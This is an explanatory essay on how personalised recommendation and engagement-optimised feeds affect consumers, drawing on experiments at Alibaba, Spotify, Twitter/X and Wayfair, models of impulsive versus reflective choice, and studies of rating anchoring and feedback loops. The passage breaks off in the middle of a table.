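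*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared product recommendations made with and without personal data. Three of the paper's five authors worked for Alibaba. Without personal data, people clicked on 1.1% of the recommended products they saw, compared with 4.5% with it. Spending through the recommendations fell by 81%. The number of products recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the lead author's business school, and the top 1,000 took almost 90% of the views. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales through the home page, and leading sellers lost 79%. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) reports that purchases fell most among newcomers, women and people in smaller cities and towns.

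The 81% fall applies only to the app's home page, and many customers switched to search. Yuan and colleagues, who studied the same experiment, found that people without personalised recommendations spent 6.4% more through the search bar, which offset 52.8% of the spending lost on the home page. Based on their figures, customers normally spent almost seven times as much through search as through the recommendations, so combined spending fell by only about 5%.

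When the recommendations left out things that matched their past interests, shoppers put more effort into searching. They looked through 7% more products in the search results and typed longer, more specific queries. Clothes almost vanished from the home page, where views of them fell by 91%, and shoppers looked at 9% more clothes in search. Part of the benefit of personalisation is therefore a shorter route to things consumers would have bought anyway.

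Recommendations also prompted some demand. The home page without personal data showed over four times as many groceries and pieces of furniture as the personalized one, and people then looked at 26% more of them in search. Someone reminded that she has run out of bin bags benefits, but the increase does not show how many people were reminded of something they needed and how many were merely tempted. The experiment lasted one day, so it also cannot show how many people who bought nothing came back for the same item later.

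### Variety

The Alibaba results suggest that showing everyone the same list concentrates attention on a few products. Zielnicki and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Netflix using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. If ten titles each have a tenth of the viewing, the index is 0.10. If one has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, it is 0.325. In their simulations, replacing Netflix's current system with one that recommends the same popular titles to everyone raises the index by 42.5%. Basic matrix factorisation, though personalised, raises it by 37.5%. Random recommendations lower it by only 2.5%, so the current system spreads viewing almost as widely as they do.

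People's choices as a group can spread across more of a catalogue while each person's own choices narrow. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) found this pattern on Spotify, where four of the six authors worked, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the service saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try". One group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. The other group saw podcasts that a model selected based mainly on each person's music listening.

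The personalised row increased podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 7.7 to 9.9 per 100 users. The increase came from more people trying a podcast. Those who would have listened with either row did not stream more podcasts.

To measure the variety of each person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

variety = −(the sum, over categories, of share × ln(share))

Someone who plays only comedy scores 0 for variety, someone who splits their listening 90% to 10% between comedy and news scores 0.33, and someone who divides it equally scores 0.69. Among people who played any podcast, average variety was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation on variety, because personalisation also changed who listened. But the researchers estimated that the score fell by 0.07 even among people who would have listened either way.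 Differences between listeners in what they played grew by 6%.

According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), an experiment with online retailers by Lee and Hosanagar found that individual customers bought a wider range of products, but sales as a whole became more concentrated. Holtz and colleagues explain how both can happen. Suppose four customers each buy a different product, A, B, C or D, and a recommender then leads all four to buy A and B. Each customer now buys two products instead of one, but the shop sells two different products instead of four.

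The two experiments used different algorithms, and Lee and Hosanagar counted products while Holtz and colleagues counted categories. Their baselines also differed, since the retailers introduced recommendations, whereas Spotify replaced a list of popular podcasts with a personal one. Recommendation therefore has no single effect on variety.

More variety is not always better for the consumer either. A listener devoted to true crime may want ten true crime podcasts. Holtz and colleagues cite an observational study in which Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave, but those users may differ from others in many other ways. The survey also describes a study of the Chinese shopping sites Jingdong and Taobao in which recommendations reinforced people's existing preferences and lowered the quality of their decisions.

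### Better purchases

Clicks, streams and sales show that people respond to personalised recommendations, but not whether they end up with better things. Wan and colleagues studied what shoppers bought and how much they paid. For nine weeks in 2015, a mid-sized American retailer with over 35,000 products online showed half its visitors four related products beside each item they viewed. The other half saw none. The retailer did not use the suggestions to push profitable goods or clear old stock.

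Among 573,665 product searches, 6.1% of those with recommendations ended in a purchase, compared with 6.0% of those without. Buyers who had seen recommendations paid $0.40 less on average, or about 1% of the price of the products people viewed, which was around $39. The saving was larger in categories where prices varied more, which is consistent with recommendations helping people find cheaper alternatives. For each additional recommended product they opened, people viewed 0.65 fewer category pages and 0.12 fewer pages of search results.

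A lower price is a gain only if the product is as good. Wan and colleagues also report that the purchases fitted shoppers' tastes better, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence on price because it depends on the retailer's own affinity score. That score reflects how often past visitors viewed or bought two products together. The recommender chose its suggestions by the same score, so people who followed them were bound to see higher-scoring products. Recalculating the scores from visitors who saw no recommendations gave similar results but did not remove this circularity.

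*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) estimates the benefit in dollars for rankings on a booking platform, though these were not personalised. Compared with a random order, a ranking designed to help consumers was worth $8.15 to each person who booked, or $0.14 averaged over all consumers, most of whom booked nothing. It also raised the platform's revenue by 12.0%. Another ranking raised revenue by 16.3% but was worth less to consumers, at $5.65 for each person who booked.

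The closest measure of what personalisation itself is worth to consumers comes from a large randomised experiment at the online furniture retailer Wayfair. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) compares customers who saw products in a personalised order with customers who saw a uniform ranking based on bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more. The extra searching could be a good or bad sign, since people may look further because they keep finding good options or because they cannot find one.

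Donnelly and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how people search and choose, and used it to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay. They also inferred from the retailer's rankings that its algorithm gave some weight to profit. Personalised rankings still increased consumer surplus substantially. The researchers suggest that a retailer may have good reason to serve its customers well, because it wants them to come back. That reason may be weaker where sellers pay for prominent placement.

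Even this estimate relies on inferring what products are worth to people from how they search and what they buy. If someone orders an armchair on impulse and regrets it a month later, the model still counts the purchase as evidence that they wanted it.

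## When people click on what they do not want

A model that treats every purchase as evidence of what the buyer wanted cannot account for a buyer who regrets an armchair. Kleinberg and colleagues account for such regret by giving each person an impulsive and a reflective self, as in their example of the party guest. Their model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows how a feed can keep people using it for longer while doing them less good.

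### A session with two selves

Someone opens an app and watches one video after another. Four quantities determine how the session goes:

- p is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self is still interested in more.
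- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done in that time.

Once the reflective self has had enough, it gains nothing from further videos. But it can close the app only when the impulsive self is not hooked, so the session has two parts, before and after the reflective self has had enough.

The first part lasts as long as the reflective self is interested. The person watches one video for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the average number of videos in this part is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each video brings a benefit of v and a loss of W. Both selves would keep watching during this part, so it doesn't matter which one is in charge.

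In the second part, the person watches videos that only the impulsive self wants. There is a first unwanted video with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Each of these brings nothing and still costs W. Adding the two parts gives

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows from experience how much a visit benefits the user on average, and it opens the app only if that benefit is positive.

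If W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, the reflective self wants five videos on average, and the rest depends on p.

| p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| Above about 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

As the videos become more compulsive, sessions grow longer and the benefit shrinks. Just above 0.71 the benefit would turn negative, so the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the heaviest users.

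They also prove that when a platform can change only p, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. As long as a visit is still worth something to the user, the platform can gain a little more viewing by making the videos slightly more compulsive. These gains stop only when the user would be equally happy never opening the app.

### What session length cannot reveal

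The well-meaning platform in this model can measure only how long people stay. Suppose it tests two changes to a feed with p at 0 and q at 0.8. One adds videos that keep the reflective self interested for longer, raising q to about 0.83. The other adds more compulsive videos, raising p to 0.5. Both lengthen the average session from five videos to six, but the first raises the benefit from 2.5 to 3, while the second lowers it to 1.5. A designer who looks only at session length would consider the two changes equally good.

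Some improvements would not change session length. For example, raising the value of a video, v, from 1.5 to 2 would double the benefit, from 2.5 to 5, but v does not appear in the formula for session length. Taking the decision away from the platform would not help either. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in built by a charity to reorder the feed would make the same mistake if it relied on the same behaviour.

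In practice, compulsive videos may also be more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore consider a feed in which v rises with p. Suppose that v is 1.5 plus p, so that a feed with p at 0.5 offers videos worth 2 each. The user's benefit now grows from 2.5 when p is 0 to a peak of about 4 when p is 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 videos. A platform that maximises session length will keep raising p to about 0.87, where people watch almost 12 videos and gain nothing. Up to the peak, users benefit more as sessions get longer, so the platform's own experience would encourage it to keep raising p.

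Letting people pick from a menu does not remove the problem. Having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but each thumbnail is another chance to tempt it. If each thumbnail has a 0.2 probability of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.67 with five thumbnails and 0.89 with ten. In an extension of the model, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. Exceptions occur because a longer menu can also make the reflective self more selective about staying.

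### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that there are only two reasons the feed with the most engagement can differ from the one that is best for users. The most engaging feed may be more compulsive, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen even when the impulsive self plays no part. The researchers do not conclude that platforms should ignore engagement.

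A person with a dripping tap might find clear videos worth 3 each and be satisfied after two on average, for a benefit of 4. A drawn-out series worth 1.5 per episode would keep her watching for five episodes, for a benefit of 2.5. Ranking by engagement favours the series because she watches more of it, even though it benefits her less.

If neither reason applies, as with the host and the salad bowl, maximising engagement works well. Suppose that no video has a p above 0.1, that all have values within 0.05 of 1.5, and that people would watch five videos in the feed that is best for them. By the paper's formula, users of a platform that maximised engagement would lose at most about 0.67 in benefit. The loss approaches zero as the videos become less compulsive and more alike in value.

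The number of people who visit is one sign a platform can use to judge which case it is in. In the first example, someone with better things to do, for whom W is 1.2, would visit when p is 0 or 0.5 but not when it is 0.7. If sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, the feed is probably becoming more compulsive. A platform that averaged only over the people who still came would miss this.

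Surveys help too, even small ones. In the model, satisfaction among people with very long sessions keeps rising with session length if q is greater than p, because a long session then usually means lasting interest, and falls if p is greater than q. A prompt to take a break is another test. It has little effect on someone who is still interested but gives the reflective self of a hooked viewer a chance to leave, so if many people close the app at the prompt, they were probably watching compulsively. Autoplay has the opposite effect. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform that turns it on and finds that viewing of celebrity gossip rises far more than viewing of science videos, which would suggest that the gossip is more compulsive.

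All this depends on the simplifying assumptions that the items in the model do not change in response to the user and that the user does not form habits.

### Steering a feed by ignoring it

A user who knows her own weakness might try to retrain her feed by refusing recommendations that tempt her. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead she would have to plan. In Shirali's model, the user's reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive self decides how long she stays with it.

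One of Shirali's examples is a person who plays music while working. She wants calm pieces, but she is also a fan of a singer whose absorbing songs distract her. The platform earns more from the singer's songs because they keep her listening for longer. Suppose recommending a calm piece is worth 1 to her and recommending one of the singer's songs is worth 0.8.

If she accepts the singer every time, she gets 0.8 per recommendation. If she refuses the first, she gets nothing for it, but the system infers what she wants and then offers calm music worth 1 each time. After n recommendations she has either 0.8n or n − 1, so refusing pays only if n is greater than 5. In general, she must look further ahead than

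critical horizon = r(b) ÷ (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the reward from the item she would rather have and r(a) the reward from the tempting one. Someone with a shorter horizon accepts the singer's songs every time and the system goes on serving them. With rewards of 1 and 0.95, the critical horizon is 20 recommendations, although in that case giving in also costs her less.

The difficulty depends on other users. The formula applies when their behaviour has already led the system to favour the tempting item. If people like her make up a large enough share of the audience, occasional refusals are enough.

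Shirali then adds a button that gives the user nothing and takes a little effort to press, but the system can observe when she presses it. Suppose that the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm music, and that pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.1. The button lets her show that she would prefer something else without refusing the tempting song outright. She can accept the song about half the time, which gives her 0.4 on average, and press the button. Her first step now brings 0.3 instead of nothing, and the critical horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

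The "not interested" button on X resembles this signal, since a predicted press counts heavily against a post. But the model makes real systems look better than they are, because it assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the system already has accurate information about how every kind of user behaves. Users of a real platform can't know how many presses will be enough.

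### What Twitter users said about their feeds

To test whether engagement and benefit differ in practice, researchers have to measure what people want separately from what they click. Milli and colleagues did this in an audit of Twitter that they ran in February 2023 and published in final form in 2025. They asked the 806 participants whether they wanted to see tweets like those in their ranked and chronological timelines. A browser extension covered the screen while it collected the ranked tweets.

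The differences below are in standard deviations, with the chronological timeline as the baseline.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | not measured | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues' first report of the audit gives the percentages behind some of these figures. Of the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% contained hostility towards an out-group, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Most of the anger was therefore already present in the accounts people followed, and the ranking added to it.

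The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, because a platform would want people to come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The ranking seems to have selected tweets that provoked a reaction of any kind.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the theory. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, which by the logic of revealed preference means that they like it better. When asked, users said they liked it only slightly better overall, and they liked its political tweets less. The audit does not suggest that the whole ranking worked against users. But engagement is misleading as long as some kinds of content, such as angry politics, are more compulsive than others.

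Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person had rated highest. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, because people also gave high ratings to tweets that criticised their opponents.

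The researchers sharply reduced the hostility with a small adjustment. Many tweets had the same rating, and they broke ties in favour of the less hostile tweet instead of at random. This did not give people more tweets from their own side.

The re-ranking was limited to about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might find civil posts by opponents that readers would welcome. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and the pattern of emotion and hostility was the same.

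### Following one thing and replying to another

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), an audit of X with a different method, gives a possible reason for the gap. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in those posts, and with the values that made a post more likely to reach the main feed.

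The values in posts from followed accounts correlated with people's own values at 0.30, while the values that X's algorithm amplified correlated with them at −0.15. A negative correlation means that the values a person ranks high tend to rank low among those the algorithm amplifies. People had chosen accounts that roughly reflected what they cared about, and the algorithm tended to promote the posts from those accounts that reflected it less.

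Epstein and colleagues suggest that differences between kinds of engagement explain this. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, apparently because people often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but X has weighted predicted replies heavily, so replies may drive a feedback loop in which people who argue with offensive posts are shown more of them.

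The evidence for that loop is suggestive. The engagement data came from only 149 people, who made 961 likes, reposts and replies in total, and the study did not randomly assign them to reply more or less. When the study was repeated, the correlation stayed negative for Democrats (−0.20) but became slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). Also, a post that conflicts with a person's values is not necessarily unwanted, since someone who cares about nature may want to read the arguments of someone who does not.

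### Paying people to use an app less

People give up nothing when they rate a tweet, so their ratings may not mean much. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report an experiment in which people could act on what they said. In 2020 the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook adverts and had them install an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

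Economists usually call a behaviour addictive only if it involves both habit formation, in which using something today increases use tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people intend to cut down but fail. The experiment measured each with a separate random assignment.

To measure habit formation, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

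To measure self-control, the researchers gave another group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Limits took effect the next day, so people chose them before they faced the temptation, which comes close to letting the reflective self decide alone. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% used the tool, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which by the ordinary standard of revealed preference means they wanted their use restricted.

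Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

How bad this is depends on how much a person values the rest of her viewing. As a rough translation into the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, suppose she wants five videos and the time each video takes is worth 1 to her. If 31% of her viewing is unwanted, she watches about 2.25 videos too many. If each video she wants is worth 1.5, her benefit falls from 2.5 to 0.25, and the app is barely worth opening. If each is worth 3, her benefit falls from 10 to 7.75, and the unwanted videos are a minor drawback of something she values.

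Allcott and colleagues put the actual loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all American users. They compare this with estimates that single platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, and conclude that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a good deal from it. The effects on wellbeing were also modest. The paid group's score rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, while the improvement in the group with limits was too small to distinguish from chance.

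The experiment measured use of whole apps, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. It also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread across most platforms. The survey guided participants through setting their limits, whereas far fewer people use tools they have to find in a settings menu. The participants were volunteers, but the estimated effect of self-control problems increased when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble American adults.

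### Hiding hostile posts

Researchers can learn what a kind of content does by removing it and leaving the rest of the feed alone. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, with 742 people who installed a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for half of the participants, the treatment group, without telling them when the hiding started. It hid any text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten readers would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

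Over six weeks, this removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that the treatment group would have seen in the browser, and lowered the average toxicity of what remained by 73%. One of the researchers wrote in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the platforms kept trying to serve the treatment group as much toxic material as before.

People used the cleaner feeds less. An index of engagement that combined time, reactions, posts, adverts seen and other measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations. People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of about 9%, and saw 27% fewer adverts there. The toxicity of what participants wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts.

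A strict believer in revealed preference would infer that hiding the posts made people worse off. These people also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. They may have missed the arguments and looked for them elsewhere, or hostile posts may have been drawing them into comment sections they did not enjoy, and they used the extra time for something else. The field experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

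Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 4,120 people to measure engagement and benefit separately. They measured engagement by recording whether people clicked to read the comments under a post. To measure benefit, they asked people how much money they would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. People who enjoy such posts should ask for less than people who dislike them.

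People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. The extra clicks took up their time and earned them nothing. There was some evidence that people demanded more payment to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, and they found it less entertaining. Profanity without hate did not change the payment they demanded, and they found profane posts more entertaining than the clean versions.

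Curiosity about a quarrel can raise engagement whether or not people are glad to have seen it. A classifier that hides both swearing and hatred will remove some posts people dislike and some they enjoy, and we cannot tell which are which by counting clicks.

### Are stated preferences any more reliable?

Economists distrust stated preferences because what people say may not predict what they do, and because people tend to give respectable answers. In the Twitter audit, for example, someone who enjoys political fights might well deny it.

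Another difficulty is that most people find it harder than they expect to describe the feed they want, even when no one is being dishonest. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to do this, and software then built the feed they described from real posts on the social network Bluesky. People ask for "funny posts" without considering how much sarcasm they can stand, or for news without deciding whether they want opinion pieces.

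The researchers then gave everyone another attempt. One group revised its descriptions alone, following written instructions, and the new feeds were on average no better than the first ones. The other group answered questions from an AI interviewer, which asked what the feed was for and raised cases they had not thought of. In that group, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the old one, and 23% had no preference. People's first descriptions were a poor guide to what they would like, a problem Popowski and colleagues call an articulation gap.

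In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 young American adults who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers tried to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer by asking participants to design a feed for an imaginary person. Participants chose sources that were more reliable than those in a feed built for engagement, and they found the result more satisfying. They still left room for entertainment. But the researchers had selected people who showed a gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study cannot show how common that gap is. People may also make more high-minded choices for a stranger than for themselves.

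These are good reasons not to replace one faulty measure with another, but weaker reasons for going back to clicks, because clicks depend on circumstances at least as much as answers do. A viewer watches more when autoplay is on, but nobody thinks autoplay has changed what she values.

Contrasting what people say with what they do also leaves out the most informative evidence. The people who set limits for the following day, and were willing to pay for the tool, revealed a preference through their actions, as did the people who demanded more money to read hateful posts. Both sides of the dispute can accept such choices as evidence, but they still disagree about which choice to believe when a person decides one thing in advance and another in the moment.

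People can misjudge what they will enjoy both when they plan and when they choose in the moment. A person planning her evening may underestimate how much she will enjoy a film. She may also overestimate how much she will enjoy the next clip when she is in the middle of a celebrity gossip binge. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the planner is right. Better evidence would come from also asking people afterwards, and from checking whether they still want the limits they set after living with them. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the effect of the limits did not fade over the weeks, which suggests that most people did not come to regret them.

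### Whose judgement should prevail

People may often watch things they would rather not, but that alone does not mean someone else should stop them. About 42% of the participants in the digital addiction experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, and a restriction on everyone would take something from them to help others. Removing an app would also take away the much larger value that even people with self-control problems get from it.

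This objection is strong against a platform or government that decides what is good for people, but weaker against tools that carry out a person's own earlier decision. It also applies to feeds that rank by predicted clicks, because they already favor people's impulses over their considered preferences. Every ranking favors some preferences over others, though some make it easier for people to change which ones.

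Allcott and colleagues propose a way to test whether a particular feature is addictive without judging the content. They count a feature as addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. A feature that people would choose in advance is merely engaging, however much time they spend on it. An endless feed that someone wishes she could switch off would therefore count as addictive, while a gripping series she looks forward to all day would not. The researchers add that there is still little evidence about which features are addictive and which are merely engaging.

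A limit that people can dismiss with one tap lets them act on impulse, but one they can't lift will sometimes lock them out when they have a good reason to continue, and they may then abandon the tool. In the experiment, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned people limits they could extend at once, limits they could extend after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or limits they could not extend at all. The reasoning behind the wait is that temptation fades quickly, so someone deciding now whether to watch in two minutes is closer to the state of mind in which she set the limit.

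Voluntary tools depend on people knowing that they need them. Participants in the experiment consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones in future. Someone who expects to use their phone less than usual tonight sees no reason to set a limit, but may be the person who would benefit most from one. Allcott and colleagues suggest that platforms could prompt everyone to consider a limit, or set one by default that each user can change or remove. A default would reach people who do not notice their own overuse, but it would also be a small interruption for the many who are content with how much they use their phones.

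## How recommendations change what people want

Months of recommendations may change what people want. A limit that someone sets on tomorrow night's viewing is useful only if they still want the limit then. Tests of self-control don't account for such changes, because they compare what people want with what they do and treat the wants as fixed.

A listener who played almost no jazz in January might play it every day in July, after her music app has recommended it for six months. She may have had a taste for jazz already, and would have enjoyed the same records in January if she had heard them. Or jazz may have bored her at first, and she came to like it through repeated listening. The predicted rating that the app displays beside every album may also have raised her own ratings without raising her enjoyment. Or her tastes may not have changed, and she just plays what the app shows her, which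 is now mostly jazz.

The clearest example of a preference shift is an acquired taste, where a consumer comes to enjoy something she did not enjoy before. When she discovers something she would already have enjoyed, her requests change but her tastes do not. The platform's records could look much the same in both cases.

| Explanation | What has changed | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
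| Discovery | What she knows about her tastes | She enjoyed jazz from the first few hearings |
| Acquisition | How much she enjoys jazz | Her enjoyment rose as she heard more of it |
| Echoing the app | The ratings she gives | Her ratings fall when the app hides its predictions |
| Fewer alternatives | What the app offers her | She returns to her old mix once the app offers it again |

Discovery and acquisition are the hardest to tell apart. Someone may need to hear jazz several times to discover that they like it, even if their taste never changed, because one hearing on a bad day is a poor test.

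### Ratings that follow the prediction

When people estimate something uncertain, they tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang, 2011) reports three laboratory experiments that tested whether people anchor on a recommender's predicted rating.

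In the first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. The researchers gave most of them a made-up prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, and said it came from a recommender system.

| When and how the prediction appeared | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
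| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The gap of 0.70 in the top row is 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect for a single made-up prediction.

A predicted rating shown after the episode cannot have changed the experience of watching it, yet it moved viewers' ratings about as much as one shown beforehand. The effect therefore probably arises when people decide what rating to give, which suggests they are echoing the prediction rather than developing a new taste. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two timings. Warning viewers that the system was still in development shrank the gap to 0.25, which could be chance. Viewers seem to have treated the prediction as evidence, which may be reasonable for someone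 torn between three stars and four.

The second experiment used a working recommender to predict how 197 people would rate shows they had not seen. Each person then watched and rated one of these shows. Some people saw the true prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw none. On average, ratings were 0.40 above the true prediction when the researchers had raised it and 0.12 below when they had lowered it, a gap of 0.53 standard deviations. Seeing an accurate prediction had little effect on the average rating, which was 0.13 above the true prediction for people who saw it and 0.14 above for people who saw no prediction.

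In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, many of which appeared next to predictions that the researchers had shifted by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Ratings moved by 0.35 points for each point of shift. The correlation between the shift and the rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across participants, so some people ignored the predictions or even went against them.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences*, the journal version of this work, treats the ratings as preferences that viewers construct when asked. On that view, viewers had no settled opinion of the sitcom for the number to distort. A more cautious interpretation is that the number changed the rating viewers gave but not how much they liked the show. Ratings alone cannot show which interpretation is correct.

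### Paying more for a higher score

Naming a price commits people to more than choosing a number of stars, so the same researchers asked students how much they would pay for digital songs. Each song carried a star rating presented as a prediction of how much the student would like it. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* covers three experiments with 169 students in total, according to the researchers' own summary, reposted by Low (2018). The ratings were random in the first experiment and were real predictions with deliberate errors in the second. In the third, students had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price.

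Higher ratings raised the price students were willing to pay in all three experiments. The Carlson School, the business school where two of the researchers worked, puts the increase at 10% to 15% for each extra star. Figures in the appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* show that the displayed stars affected the price less than the students' tastes did, as estimated by the recommender. In the first experiment, an extra random star raised the price 56% as much as an extra star of estimated liking. In the other two, it raised the price about a quarter as much.

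The third experiment is the most telling, because the students had just heard the music. They had less need of a prediction, yet it still affected how much they said a song was worth to them. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, concludes that recommendations shape preferences as well as reflecting them. But an anchor can move a stated price, just as it moves a rating, without changing how much someone likes a song. To tell whether the students had come to like the songs the system overrated, researchers would need to know how often the students played them a month later.

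Designers can weaken the effect but perhaps not eliminate it. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) compared ways of displaying a predicted rating. Graphics biased people less than numbers did, but none of the designs removed the bias completely.

### How the loop works

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that anchored ratings contaminate the data a recommender is trained on and make its later recommendations worse. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars, but the system shows her a prediction of 4. If each point of error pulls her rating 0.35 points toward the prediction, as in the joke experiment, she gives the film 3.35. The system's measured error is then 0.65 instead of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is.

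This error need not grow. If the system predicts 3.35 for the next film, which she would otherwise rate 3, she gives it 3.12, and she gives the film after that 3.04. Each rating carries over only about a third of the previous error. Adomavicius and colleagues left open how far people might drift if a system kept giving them biased predictions.

A loop based on what people play can behave quite differently. Suppose the app recommends jazz and folk in equal numbers, and the listener plays 55% of the jazz tracks it offers and 50% of the folk. From 50 tracks of each, she plays 27.5 of jazz and 25 of folk on average. If the app sets the next mix in proportion to her plays, jazz gets 52.4% of the feed. She then plays still more jazz, because there is more of it. In each round,

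new ratio of jazz to folk = old ratio × (0.55 ÷ 0.50)

The ratio grows by a tenth each time, without limit. Theorists call a feedback loop degenerate when it keeps moving further from its starting point instead of settling. A slight lean towards jazz eventually produces a feed of almost nothing but jazz, even though her tastes have not changed.

Her tastes may change too. The second row of the table below shows what happens if hearing jazz makes her more receptive to it, so that the share of jazz tracks she plays rises by one percentage point every round. In the third row, her tastes stay fixed, but the app splits a fifth of its recommendations equally between jazz and folk, whatever she has played.

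| | Jazz in the feed at the start | After 10 rounds | After 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | 50% | 72% | 91% |
| Growing taste for jazz | 50% | 85% | over 99% |
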